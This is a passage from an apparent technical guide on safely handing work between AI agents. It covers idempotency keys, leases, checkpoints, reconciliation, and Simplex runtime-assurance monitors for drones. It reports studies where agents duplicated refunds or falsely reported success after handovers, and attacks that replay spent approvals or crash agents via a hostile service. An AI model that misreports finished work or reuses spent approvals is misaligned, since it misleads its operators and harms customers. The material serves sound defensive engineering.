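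- *Repeat with different details.* Stripe returns an error, for example if B asks for $120 under the key of A's $150 refund.
- *Repeat while the first request is still running.* Stripe reports a conflict. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises waiting and trying again with the same key, because a new key could start a second refund.

The saved reply may be an error. If A's refund request ended in a server error, B gets the same error each time it repeats the request. The key prevents a second refund, but B has to find out some other way whether the first went through. In version 2 of the interface, Stripe responds to a repeated request by trying to finish the failed work and returning an updated reply.

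Services eventually delete idempotency keys, and then treat a repeated request with the same key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* specifies a window of 30 minutes. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 and uses a 30-day window in version 2, while Adyen's *API idempotency* specifies at least seven days. If A stops responding on Friday evening and B takes over on Monday, A's key may no longer prevent a second refund.

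A key may also work only within one account or region. Adyen compares keys across a company's whole account but not between regions, so B can use A's key with its own credentials only within the same region. The draft standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) suggests that services combine the key with other information about the sender, to stop one client from reading another's saved replies. If that information includes the agent's credentials, the service will treat A's key as new when B sends it. The shop should test whether B can reuse A's keys before relying on them for handovers.

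### The refund with and without A's key

Liu and colleagues' RetryBench derives the consequences of each decision an agent can make after a timeout. The table applies its results to B. The correct number of refunds is again one.

| B's decision | A never sent the request | A's request is still on its way | Paid, but not yet visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the refund with A's key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
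| Sends the refund with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves the case open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes the case as paid | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B can send the request with A's key without knowing whether A's request went through. If A never sent the request, the service treats B's as the first and pays it. If the service has already paid, B receives the reply that A missed. If A's request is still on its way when B's arrives, the service pays B's and answers A's with the saved reply. This works only if A's original request carried the key, because a key that B adds later can't protect a request sent without one.

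From this, Liu and colleagues derive the rule that a retry is justified only if a valid key protects the action, or if B has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An empty payment record is not enough proof. B can break the rule and still get a good result by luck, as the first column shows for a new key, so RetryBench scores the decision separately from its result.

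Li proves that keys are sufficient if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The sender then only has to repeat the request with the same key until it gets a reply. At most one copy of the request takes effect, even if the network delivers a copy twice, and the reply shows that one did.

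### Passing the key to the successor

When B takes over from A, it needs a new fencing token but must keep the same idempotency key. Many systems get this wrong because they create keys for a single agent that retries its own requests. Stripe's client software, for example, can generate a key and reuse it for automatic retries. For retries that continue after a program restarts, Stripe tells developers to create and save the key themselves, and the same applies to a handover.

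*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the approximate time. That works when an agent repeats its own request shortly afterwards. But B has a different identity and acts later, so it would calculate a different key for the same refund. SoundGate's duplicate check would not catch a duplicate refund made this way, since it covers only one run. The shop could instead base the key on the refund case, such as "refund-case-8841", and leave out the agent, the epoch and the time.

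An ordinary program should save the key and attach it to the request, because models do not always reuse the right one. In Li's tests, agents used the original key 432 times to repeat a request that was still on its way, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. When the first request had no key, 68% of 56 repeats caused duplicates. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

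The wording of a log can also mislead a model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key for an action together with an unrelated one. When the prompt called the unrelated key a "candidate recovery key", the model used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11 and left the action unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "alternative key string", the model used the valid key 39 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always used the valid key. The problem could still matter in a handover because a successor may inherit a log full of old keys.

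A program could also derive the key from the exact contents of the request. Trofimov and Novikov checked what this would have done in 30 recoveries that caused harm. Such a key would have recognised every harmful action as a repeat in 14 of them, or in up to 18 with looser matching. But it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as adding a product to a cart again after emptying it, in 30 recoveries, most of which caused no harm. Similarly, if the shop owed a customer two $20 refunds for two broken cups, the second refund would look like a repeat of the first. A key based on the refund case avoids this problem and still works if an agent restored from an old copy of its state words the request differently.

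### What matters most: the model, its software or the service

Li compared these three in 25,930 simulated episodes. The tests varied the model, the *harness* (the software that runs a model and carries out its tool calls), and the *tool contract* (what each service guarantees, such as whether it accepts a key). At first, only 2 of the 11 kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key.

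When a check could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the contract for 30%. When a check could not help, because a request was still on its way or the network had delivered it twice, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%.

Li then let every such action accept a key and changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without further help, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The table shows how often four models duplicated an action after different faults. In the last column, a program also attached keys automatically and checked before letting the agent retry.

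| Fault | Few services accept keys | Every service accepts keys | Keys attached automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action completed, reply lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Action completed, server reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Duplicate delivery of a request is the hardest fault for an agent to notice because the agent receives an ordinary success message. Only a key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate. Under the original contract, even a hypothetical program that knew about every request in transit could raise the share of actions done exactly once to only 87%, mostly because of duplicate delivery.

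The choice of harness made little difference. Under the original contract, three commercial or open-source harnesses and a minimal one produced duplicates in 26% to 30% of episodes. When keys were available everywhere, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the four harnesses. But automatically and silently repeating failed requests, a common software default, lowered the share of actions done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

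The services were simulated, so the rates for real services will differ. The agents were also repeating their own requests and could see any key they had already used. B can do as well only if it receives A's key.

### Checking before acting again

If the payment service does not accept keys, B can check whether A's refund exists before sending another. Li's proof shows that this check fails if A's request can arrive later than B is willing to wait. The service's records may also lag behind its payments. If a request takes effect within Δ seconds of being sent and the record lags by at most λ seconds, B has to wait Δ + λ seconds after the last moment A could have sent it. If Δ is 90 and λ is 120, the wait is three and a half minutes.

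In 123 episodes of Li's tests, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating an action whose original request was still on its way, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were waiting for the record to update, but they timed the wait from the error message and did not allow for the request arriving late.

Having a record to check can lead models to duplicate more actions. The six strongest models duplicated 28% of actions when the record was up to date and 31% when it lagged, but only 13% when they could not look up results, because they usually asked a person instead.

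A useful check also has to test the whole result. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues list four ways in which a tool's reply can mislead an agent:

- *Timeout after dispatch.* The action may have happened, but the reply did not arrive.
- *Delayed visibility.* The action happened, but the record does not show it yet.
- *Partial success.* Only part of the action took effect, even if the service reported success.
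- *Stale conflict.* The action failed because somebody else had changed the record since the agent last read it.

Their software checks the state after an unclear reply and classifies the action as complete, incomplete or unknown. It retries only if the action is incomplete. For the refund, it would have to check the order and the amount, since another refund might exist for a different complaint.

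At the highest fault level, the software reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in one task and from 76% to 20% in the other. This comparison favors the software because the other agents had instructions to retry without checking. In a separate test, checking and never retrying did slightly better than checking and then retrying, with duplicates in about 20% of runs compared with 28%. The results come from one small model, with 25 runs per setting in the main comparison, so they mainly support checking first and do not show that retries are a bad idea in general.

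### Harm that a key cannot prevent

The harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov studied could happen even when no message was lost. For example, a block of code might add an item to a cart and create an address, then fail while placing the order.

The researchers randomly sampled 200 such failures, half from models released before 2025 and half from newer ones. They replayed the recorded code and compared copies of the databases from before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two copies confirmed that part of the block had taken effect in 145 cases. To judge the recovery, two language models independently checked the agent's next actions against its task, and one of the researchers reviewed every case labelled harmful.

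Of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 ended with a harmful change still in place. After adjusting for the larger number of older runs in the full collection, the researchers estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries do harm, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. The rate was 29.5% for the older models and 14.6% for the newer ones, but one small model supplied most of the newer runs, so the difference is weak evidence of progress in general.

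A search for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of harmful recoveries overall. It missed the deletions and the new mistakes, such as emptying a cart that the user had filled before the run. An idempotency key would not stop most of these either, because the harmful action was often the first of its kind. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what an agent may change during a recovery and comparing the result with the original task. The shop could let B refund only this order, up to $150.

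### Services without keys

The shop can prepare for an unknown outcome by keeping an *intent record*, which an ordinary program saves to durable storage before it sends a request. The record should include the order, the amount, a unique reference and the time. The program adds the result when the reply arrives. B can then tell three situations apart:

- *No intent record.* A never sent the refund, so B can send it.
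- *An intent record with a result.* B can rely on the result.
- *An intent record without a result.* The refund may or may not have happened, and B has to investigate.

The first conclusion is valid only if no request can leave before its record is safely stored. A's last note in the refund example is a simple intent record, which shows B where to look but not whether the customer received the money.

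B next compares the shop's records with the payment service's, which is called *reconciliation*. Stripe recommends storing the shop's reference with each payment object, which lets B search for that reference instead of any $150 refund. Stripe also advises checking its control panel and its *webhook events*, the messages it sends when something changes. If the outcome is still unknown 24 hours after the first request, the shop should not retry with the old key or a new one, and should contact Stripe's support if it can't establish what happened.

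Finding A's refund settles the matter. Finding nothing settles it only after the longest possible delay has passed.

Some services limit duplicate refunds even without a key. By default, Adyen does not let total refunds exceed what the customer paid, and Stripe has a similar rule. A second $150 refund would therefore fail on a $150 order but go through on a $400 order.

Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes a more precise check. The request can state how much the shop has already refunded, and Wix rejects the request if the figure is wrong. Suppose A and B both send a $150 refund that gives the earlier total as $0. Whichever succeeds first raises the total to $150, so the other fails. For this to work, both requests must include the figure. The figure counts only successful refunds, so the shop should find out how Wix treats a refund still being processed.

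### Compensation and its limits

If B discovers that the customer received two refunds, it may be able to reverse one. Engineers call this *compensation*. A *saga* is a long task divided into steps, each with an action that undoes it. If a step fails, the system undoes the earlier ones in reverse order.

Undoing an action often requires information that the action destroys. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that work on the same data at the same time, therefore divides each reversible tool into three parts. In a tool that deletes a database, for example, the first part saves a copy, the second deletes the database, and the third can restore it from the copy.

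Payments and e-mails do not fit this scheme, and CoAgent marks them as unrecoverable. Refunds are also hard to reverse. According to HexDocs' *Stripe.Services.RefundService*, the documentation for a program that connects to Stripe, a shop can cancel a refund only while the refund is waiting for the customer to act. After that, the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money.

B must also avoid reversing a refund that never took place, which is called an orphaned compensation. A reversal can itself time out, so it needs its own key and intent record. Even a successful reversal does not erase the mistake. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even after the agent refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

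### Referring the case to a person

When B can neither confirm the refund nor safely repeat it, it should leave the case open and ask a person. The person needs the intent record, the latest time at which A could have sent the request, and the results of B's checks. The person may be able to get an answer from the payment company that B could not. Until the case is settled, the shop should block other refunds for the same complaint so that a colleague does not issue a duplicate.

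Models do not always recognise when they need help. In Li's tests, the strongest models referred 87% of problems to an operator when they had no record to check, but usually trusted a record when they had one. A safety program made this worse for GPT-6 Sol by announcing that it would check before any retry. When requests were still in transit, the model asked for help in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

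The agents were no more careful with actions they could not undo. After an unclear error, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shop should therefore set the rule for referring refunds in its software rather than leave the decision to the model. The simulated operator could see the true outcome of every failed action and answered within 15 minutes, which is better service than a real shop should expect.

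### Actions that conflict

A shared key would not reveal a conflicting effect, such as a replacement item that A has already shipped. B has to search for those effects too, and if both agents are still working, the results may be out of date by the time B acts.

Lyu and colleagues describe such a conflict on a live computer cluster. One agent listed the services running a faulty version of a program, then repaired them. After the first agent made its list but before it repaired one of the services, the other agent created a trial copy of that service. The copy therefore had the faulty version but wasn't on the list. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy remained, ready for release. A search for duplicate or overlapping changes would have missed the problem because the agents had changed different things.

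The researchers built ten pairs of tasks that would interfere in this way and ran each pair ten times with each method. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. They also tested the two standard methods from databases:

- *Locks.* Each agent locks everything it reads or changes until it finishes. Agents read widely at the start, so each often held something the other needed. This caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, after each of which one agent had to start again. The pair finished only 1.04 times as fast as two agents working one after the other.
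- *Optimistic checks.* Agents work freely, and the system restarts one if another has changed something it relied on. There were 0.95 restarts per run. The pair ran at 0.93 times the speed of agents working one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

Both methods greatly improved correctness but gave up nearly all the time that working in parallel should have saved. CoAgent instead sets the agents' order in advance. When the earlier agent changes something that the later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which repairs only the affected part of its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence. In 5 of 100 runs, the later agent misjudged the notification and the result was wrong. The tasks were designed to conflict, so there would be less delay and fewer errors where agents rarely use the same things.

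The shop gains nothing by having A and B work on one refund in parallel, so it matters less that locking makes agents wait. A lease on a single order blocks only agents that need that order. CoAgent's own method would not replace the lease, because it depends on each agent reading its notifications before acting again, and A may not be reading anything. CoAgent also holds back payments until every agent earlier in its sequence has finished. If A came before B and never finished, B's refund would wait until somebody removed A from the sequence.

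## Passing on the state of the work

Once B knows what happened to the refund, it still has to finish the case, for example by e-mailing the customer and updating the order. To do that, it needs to know what A finished, what A left undone and what limits applied to the job. A's conversation history contains much of this, but it mixes facts with plans and may include approvals that are no longer valid.

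### What the successor needs

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model selects an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through, but a second model takes over before the receipt is sent. The second model must not pay again, switch to another invoice, or report success until the receipt has been sent. Even if the payment had not gone through, the second model would still have to use the invoice the user confirmed.

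For the shop, a good handover record has five parts:

| Part of the record | Entry for the refund | Possible mistake without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal and limits | Refund $150 on this order, but only after a fraud check | B skips the fraud check |
| Finished steps, with evidence | The fraud check passed, with the fraud service's reference number | B relies on a check that never took place |
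| Actions in flight | A refund request with the key "refund-case-8841" and no reply | B sends a second refund under a new key |
| Approvals | A manager approved $150 for version 7 of the order | B uses the approval after the order has changed |
| Current state of the world | The order and payment record, which B reads after raising the fence | B acts on outdated facts |

Limits are easy to lose in a handover because a successor that knows only the goal may reach it in a way that breaks them. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it but finds the scanning service down. The agent might use another scanner, or it might upload the file unscanned, which gets the file there but loses the protection. The shop's record should therefore state the fraud check as a condition of the refund, not just as a step in A's plan.

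Deng and colleagues built a system that records the fixed choices and unfinished tasks before the second model starts planning. The second model then submits a complete plan, which the system rejects if it omits a task or repeats a finished one. During execution, the system counts a task as done only when the service returns matching evidence. The researchers tested the system's parts on five collections of simulated tasks, with GPT-5.5 taking over from the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini.

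| Handover method | Average success | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 simply continues | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| It also gets the record | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| It also has to write a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| The system also checks the plan and the evidence | 70.8% | $38.80 |

GPT-5.5 scored 69.6% when it did the tasks alone from the start. Simply continuing therefore lowered the score by about 11 percentage points. The full system recovered all of that loss, but the record alone recovered only about three points, so the record helps much more if something checks the successor's plan against it.

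The record can also be incomplete. In one audit, it included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks still required. Later checks caught four of the six omissions, but the other two led to false reports of success. The audited handovers were planned and took place between working models. Writing an accurate record for an agent that has stopped responding would be harder, because some of its actions may still be in progress.

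### Checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state from which the agent can resume. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that create checkpoints. The table shows how five of them differ.

| System | What it saves | When it saves | What happens on restoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps | Later steps run again |
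| CrewAI | Task progress, results and agents' memory | After each task, by default | Finished tasks do not run again |
| Hermes | Project files | Before it changes files | The files and the latest turn of the conversation go back |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and commands | The user restores the files, the history or both |
| E2B | All files and memory, including running programs | When the developer asks | A new copy of the whole environment starts |

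None of them restores the outside world, so a payment or sent e-mail remains in place after the agent returns to an earlier state.

E2B's method adds a risk in a handover because the original keeps running after the snapshot is taken, and a developer can start several copies from that snapshot. If the shop started a copy of A while the original was slow but still running, two agents would have the same memory and any keys stored in it. The copy would need its own credentials and fencing token before it could act safely.

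### How durable execution replays a task

Under durable execution, the shop's program logs each finished step. Suppose that it has four steps:

1. The model reads the complaint and chooses a refund.
2. The fraud service checks the order.
3. The payment service refunds the customer.
4. The program e-mails the customer.

If A's machine crashes after the third step, a second machine runs the program from the beginning. It takes the results of the first three steps from the log instead of repeating them, so the first step it carries out is the e-mail. The log has to include the model's decision, because if the model decided again, it might choose a replacement item, and the program would then take different steps.

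If the machine crashes after the payment but before it records the result, the second machine will send the refund again, so this step still needs an idempotency key. Combining several actions in one step makes the problem worse. Wu and colleagues built a LangGraph program that paid an invoice and fetched the receipt in one step. An attacker who controlled the receipt service could make the step fail after the payment. LangGraph then returned to its last checkpoint, which showed an approved but unpaid invoice, and the program paid again under the same approval. Recording the payment as a separate step would have prevented this attack, but a crash between the payment and its recording would still lead to a second payment.

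The successor can use a different model. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes a platform, built on Temporal, that investigates suspicious e-mails. If one model keeps failing, another continues the investigation. Over two months in 2026, the platform also answered about 1.04 million duplicate requests with results it already had. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, although repeating an investigation mostly wastes computing and is less harmful than repeating a refund.

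### Restoring the old context or starting afresh

B can load A's whole context from a checkpoint, or it can start with an empty context and read an outside record. Loading the context preserves details that nobody thought to record, such as approaches A had tried and rejected, but it also preserves A's misunderstandings.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a technically sound snapshot can contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Restoring the latest checkpoint may therefore bring back whatever made A fail. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether agents can recover when restored to the moment just after an error, with their history intact. The basic version of the test does not tell them what went wrong.

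Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which a correctly restored checkpoint can still mislead an agent:

- *Missing state.* The agent remembers validating a file, but the system has since rebuilt the file from an old template.
- *Mismatched state.* The conversation comes from after a test, while the program code comes from before the fix that passed it.
- *A changed world.* The agent has a list of employees who may receive confidential documents, and one of them has left the company.
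- *A different result on replay.* The first run of a randomly chosen set of tests found a defect. The second run uses other tests and misses it.
- *Forgotten effects.* The agent created a password for a cloud service but has no record of it, so it creates another and leaves the first one active.

In one demonstration, a Hermes agent removed malware from a project, and a scan confirmed that the files were clean. The researchers then provoked an error, and the user restored a checkpoint of the files from before the clean-up. The agent still remembered the successful scan, so it released the infected version. The checkpoint and the scan result were both correct, but they came from different versions of the project.

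Starting afresh avoids some of these problems if B rereads the files, repeats the tests and checks current permissions. But it does not reveal effects that A never recorded, and B inherits any mistakes in the outside record. B may also spend time rediscovering what A already knew.

The better choice depends on why A failed. If its machine lost power, the context is probably sound, and restoring it saves work. If A was looping or stopped for an unknown reason, B should start from the record and use A's conversation only as evidence.

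### When the same action becomes a different request

Whichever method the shop chooses, the successor may word A's unfinished action differently. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, and a faulty reply crashes the agent.

The agent's software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the money again but makes up a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new transfer. Bob receives $1,000, and the bank's records show two apparently ordinary payments.

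The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and the model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code. Each of the 10 restores led to a duplicate transfer, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They also found reports of repeated calls or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

A conventional program that generated a random reference after the checkpoint would also generate a new one on resuming, so the test does not show that language models are uniquely prone to this mistake. A saved idempotency key would prevent the duplicate in either case.

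Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back an approval it has already used. In the researchers' example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. An employee then returns the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The agent still holds the approval but has no record of using it. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected such attempts. B should check with the approval service that an approval is still valid instead of relying on A's memory.

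#### The proposed defence

Zheng and colleagues propose placing a program called ACRFence between the agent and its tools. It logs every irreversible call with its contents and surrounding circumstances. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers that normally change between runs. ACRFence then responds in one of three ways:

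- If the new call has the same purpose as the old one, it returns the saved reply without repeating the action.
- If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, it blocks the call. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.
- If the agent is about to reuse a spent approval, it warns the agent before the call.

The researchers tested the attacks but had not built the defence, so there is no evidence yet of how often the comparison would be right. Like a key based on a request's contents, it could mistake a legitimate second refund for a repeat, and an attacker might mislead the model that compares the calls. If A crashed before any reply arrived, there would be no saved reply to return. A saved idempotency key is more reliable, so ACRFence would be more useful for services that do not accept such keys.

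### HearthNet: a complete system

*HearthNet*, the smart-home system mentioned earlier, combines an outside record, leases and a procedure for returning agents. It runs four agents on separate devices:

- The *root agent* receives the user's requests, divides them into subtasks and is the only agent that can issue leases.
- One *manager* controls lights, speakers and other devices through home-automation software.
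- A second manager runs on a phone and operates apps that other programs cannot control directly.
- The *librarian* records tasks, decisions and results in Git, a system that keeps every version of a set of files and gives each version an identifier. It cannot control any device.

Before a manager changes anything, it reads the current record and proposes an action. The root agent checks that the proposal is up to date and permitted, then issues a short lease for that action. The lease names the manager, the device, the allowed settings and the version of the record the manager based its decision on. The program that controls the device rejects a command if its lease is missing, has expired, does not cover that command or refers to an outdated version of the record. Afterwards, the manager reports the result and the librarian records it.

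If a manager fails, the root agent uses the Git record to sort that manager's subtasks into *confirmed*, *in flight* and *blocked*. It closes the confirmed subtasks and reissues those in flight only under a new lease, as described earlier. Sometimes no other manager can take over a subtask, because only the phone can operate some of the apps.

A subtask can also appear to be in progress when it is already finished, because the manager may have changed the device and crashed before reporting the change. Repeating a command to dim the lights to 60% does no harm, but retrying a refund would still require A's idempotency key to avoid issuing it twice.

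To test what happens when a failed manager returns, the researchers restarted one. It fetched the current record but then tried to repeat an old command with its old lease. The system rejected outdated commands in 5 of 5 trials and expired or invalid leases in 5 of 5, and never rejected a valid command. The librarian saved all 153 events. Checking a lease took less than 0.01 milliseconds in at least 95% of cases, while a typical request took eight seconds, mostly because of model calls.

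These results come from one installation with about ten devices. They cover the rejection of old commands but not the transfer of a failed manager's subtasks to another manager. The design assumes that agents fail by crashing, so a compromised agent might defeat it.

### Handovers between coding agents

Software projects already keep much of the record that a successor needs. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five automated workers at the design company MewDesign that plan, write, review and release code. The workers read and write shared records on GitHub instead of sending each other private summaries. Each worker rebuilds its view of the task from those records every time it runs, so a successor can start in the same way as the worker it replaces.

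After an interruption, a worker first obtains a lease and checks whether the intended effect already exists. It labels its records with the task, the stage and the exact version of the code so that a later worker can recognise finished work. Workers also check the final result by confirming which version of the software is running and whether it works, because a server once accepted a request to install new software before the running program had changed.

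Each approval applies only to one exact version. In one case, a review led to a new version after the old one had been approved and tested. The system cancelled the approval and rejected the earlier test results, without checking whether the two versions were similar enough for either to carry over.

Pang and colleagues found 50 such records across 26 work items. Five proposed changes reached the last check before a test release, and three went ahead while two did not. The researchers never deliberately interrupted a worker, so they did not establish how reliably another could resume its task. The leases lack a compare-and-set, so two workers could occasionally claim the same task.

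Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System* gives a more detailed example of replacing a coding agent. Marcus is a program that runs many coding agents in parallel, each with its own *worktree* (a separate copy of the project files) and *branch* (a separate line of saved changes). When an agent's lease expires, Marcus checks how long the agent has been silent. By default, it takes the task away if the silence has lasted more than 1.5 times that agent's typical interval between progress reports.

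The next agent receives a note with the old agent's name, branch, reported progress and time spent, and the reason Marcus replaced it. The note also contains the commands for merging the old agent's saved changes and reviewing their history. In the documentation's example, an agent dies after reporting 15% progress, and its successor receives the task about two minutes later.

Merging the branch transfers only the changes that the old agent committed to Git, so unsaved reasoning and uncommitted edits are left behind. Any mistakes in the committed code also carry over, so the successor should test the merged code before adding to it. The note is valid for 24 hours and Marcus keeps it only in memory, but a copy remains as a comment on the project's task board.

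In Anthropic's 1,000-agent experiment, the agents also claimed tasks and logged finished work in their shared database. Martin and colleagues describe this set-up but do not explain how the team replaced an agent that claimed a task and then stalled. This problem is likely at that scale. In earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine, the researchers had to stop or restart more than half because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

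iXBT reports that after about 27 minutes the lead agent postponed 47 statements that its helpers considered too difficult and assigned almost every agent to ten other statements. This shows that a shared record makes it easy to redirect working agents, but taking a task from a silent agent also requires a rule for when that agent's claim to it ends.

### How the old agent may rejoin

A may recover after B has taken over, especially if only A's connection failed. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends that agents finish their current work when the coordinating system is briefly unavailable. It also recommends reassigning tasks from agents that stop responding. If A loses contact with the coordinator but keeps running, both rules apply, and A may continue a task that now belongs to B. A should therefore continue only while its lease lasts.

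If Marcus wrongly replaces an agent that later reports progress, it creates a new lease and lets the agent continue. According to the documentation, the worst result is that the task briefly appears unassigned. But if another agent has already claimed the task, both may be working on it. Separate branches keep them from overwriting each other's files, but would not stop them from both issuing the same refund. HearthNet's rule is safer for the shop, because a returning agent cannot act without a new lease.

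A safe return would take place in this order:

1. A reconnects without permission to change anything, and its old lease and credentials remain invalid.
2. A hands over its local logs. These may show whether it sent the refund, but B should confirm the answer with the payment service.
3. The shop discards A's unsent requests and queued jobs. A should not simply resend them with a new fencing token, because the reasons for them may no longer hold.
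4. A reads the current record or starts with an empty context, and an operator or monitor checks that the original fault is gone.
5. A receives a new lease for new work. It gets the refund case back only if B releases it or loses its own lease, and then under a higher epoch number.

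## When a monitor takes over a moving machine

The shop can leave a refund unpaid while it works out which agent is in charge. But a drone flying towards a wall at 10 m/s gets 10 metres closer for every second of delay, and cutting its power, the equivalent of killing A's process, would make it fall. The successor therefore has to be ready to steer at once, and the handover has to begin while a crash can still be avoided.

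*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second condition with a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A state is *safe* only if the machine can still avoid a crash from there. A car or a hovering drone can reach safety by stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle.

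### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described a way to install new control software while a system keeps running. They demonstrated it on equipment for making semiconductors. Engineers now use the same design, often under the broader name *runtime assurance*, for aircraft, cars and robots. It has four parts:

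- The *advanced controller* does the job. It may be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The *trusted controller* is simple enough to verify. It keeps the machine safe, even if that means abandoning the job, and it computes commands continuously so that one is always ready.
- The *monitor* checks whether the machine would still be safe after carrying out the advanced controller's next command.
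- The *switch* passes only one controller's commands to the machine.

Here, the advanced controller is the old agent and the trusted controller is the successor. The switch acts as a fence by discarding anything the advanced controller sends after the handover, much as HearthNet's devices reject commands without a valid lease. This works only if the advanced controller has no other route to the motors.

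Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace that controller with a more complicated one without repeating the proof.

### When to switch

The monitor has to hand over control while the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe, whatever state the machine might reach before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the trusted controller can keep the machine safe starting from it. Once the trusted controller takes over in a recoverable state, all later states are recoverable too.

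The machine starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor accepts the advanced controller's command only if the machine will still be recoverable at the next check. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over and keeps the machine recoverable. This guarantees that the machine never reaches a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

Suppose that a drone can fly at up to 10 m/s and brake at 5 m/s². The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and a braking command takes 0.2 seconds to have an effect. If *v* is the speed, *b* the braking rate, *T* the time between checks and *δ* the delay, the drone needs a distance of

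d = v²/(2b) + v(T + δ) = 10²/(2 × 5) + 10 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 10 + 3 = 13 metres.

The monitor must therefore act if the drone is 13 metres or less from the wall at any check. If the drone is 13.5 metres away at one check, the monitor can wait. At the next check the drone is 12.5 metres away, so the monitor acts. Braking starts at 10.5 metres, and the drone stops half a metre from the wall. A real monitor would add a margin for wind and errors in measuring the distance.

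| Drone | Distance at which the monitor must act |
| --- | --- |
| As described | 13 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 16 m |
| One check per second | 22 m |
| Brakes half as strong | 23 m |
| Top speed of 20 m/s | 46 m |

For a slower drone, the calculation must allow for acceleration as well as current speed. At 6 m/s, the formula alone would give 5.4 metres. But if the drone can accelerate at 5 m/s², a faulty controller could bring it to 7.5 m/s before the brakes took effect. The drone would cover about 2 metres in that time and need another 5.6 to stop, so the monitor has to act at about 7.7 metres.

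Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the trusted controller's recovery at every check. Working them out in advance reduces computation during operation but is hard for complicated machines. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that precomputed rules can be too cautious. For example, a monitor that stopped the drone 25 metres from every wall would be safe but might make the drone useless indoors.

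### Loss of signal

If the drone is 50 metres from the wall, it can fly on for (50 − 13)/10 = 3.7 seconds before the monitor must act. The longest safe wait depends on the distance and speed, so the monitor does not need to work out why the advanced controller has gone silent or guess a timeout from past heartbeats. An obstacle moving towards the drone would shorten the wait.

The simplest policy is to treat a missing command as an unsafe one and switch immediately. That interrupts the job whenever a single message goes missing, so when the machine is far from any obstacle, it may be better to wait until a few more are missed. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that incoming data are within a reasonable range, because a faulty component may keep sending nonsensical signals.

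### Switching back and forth

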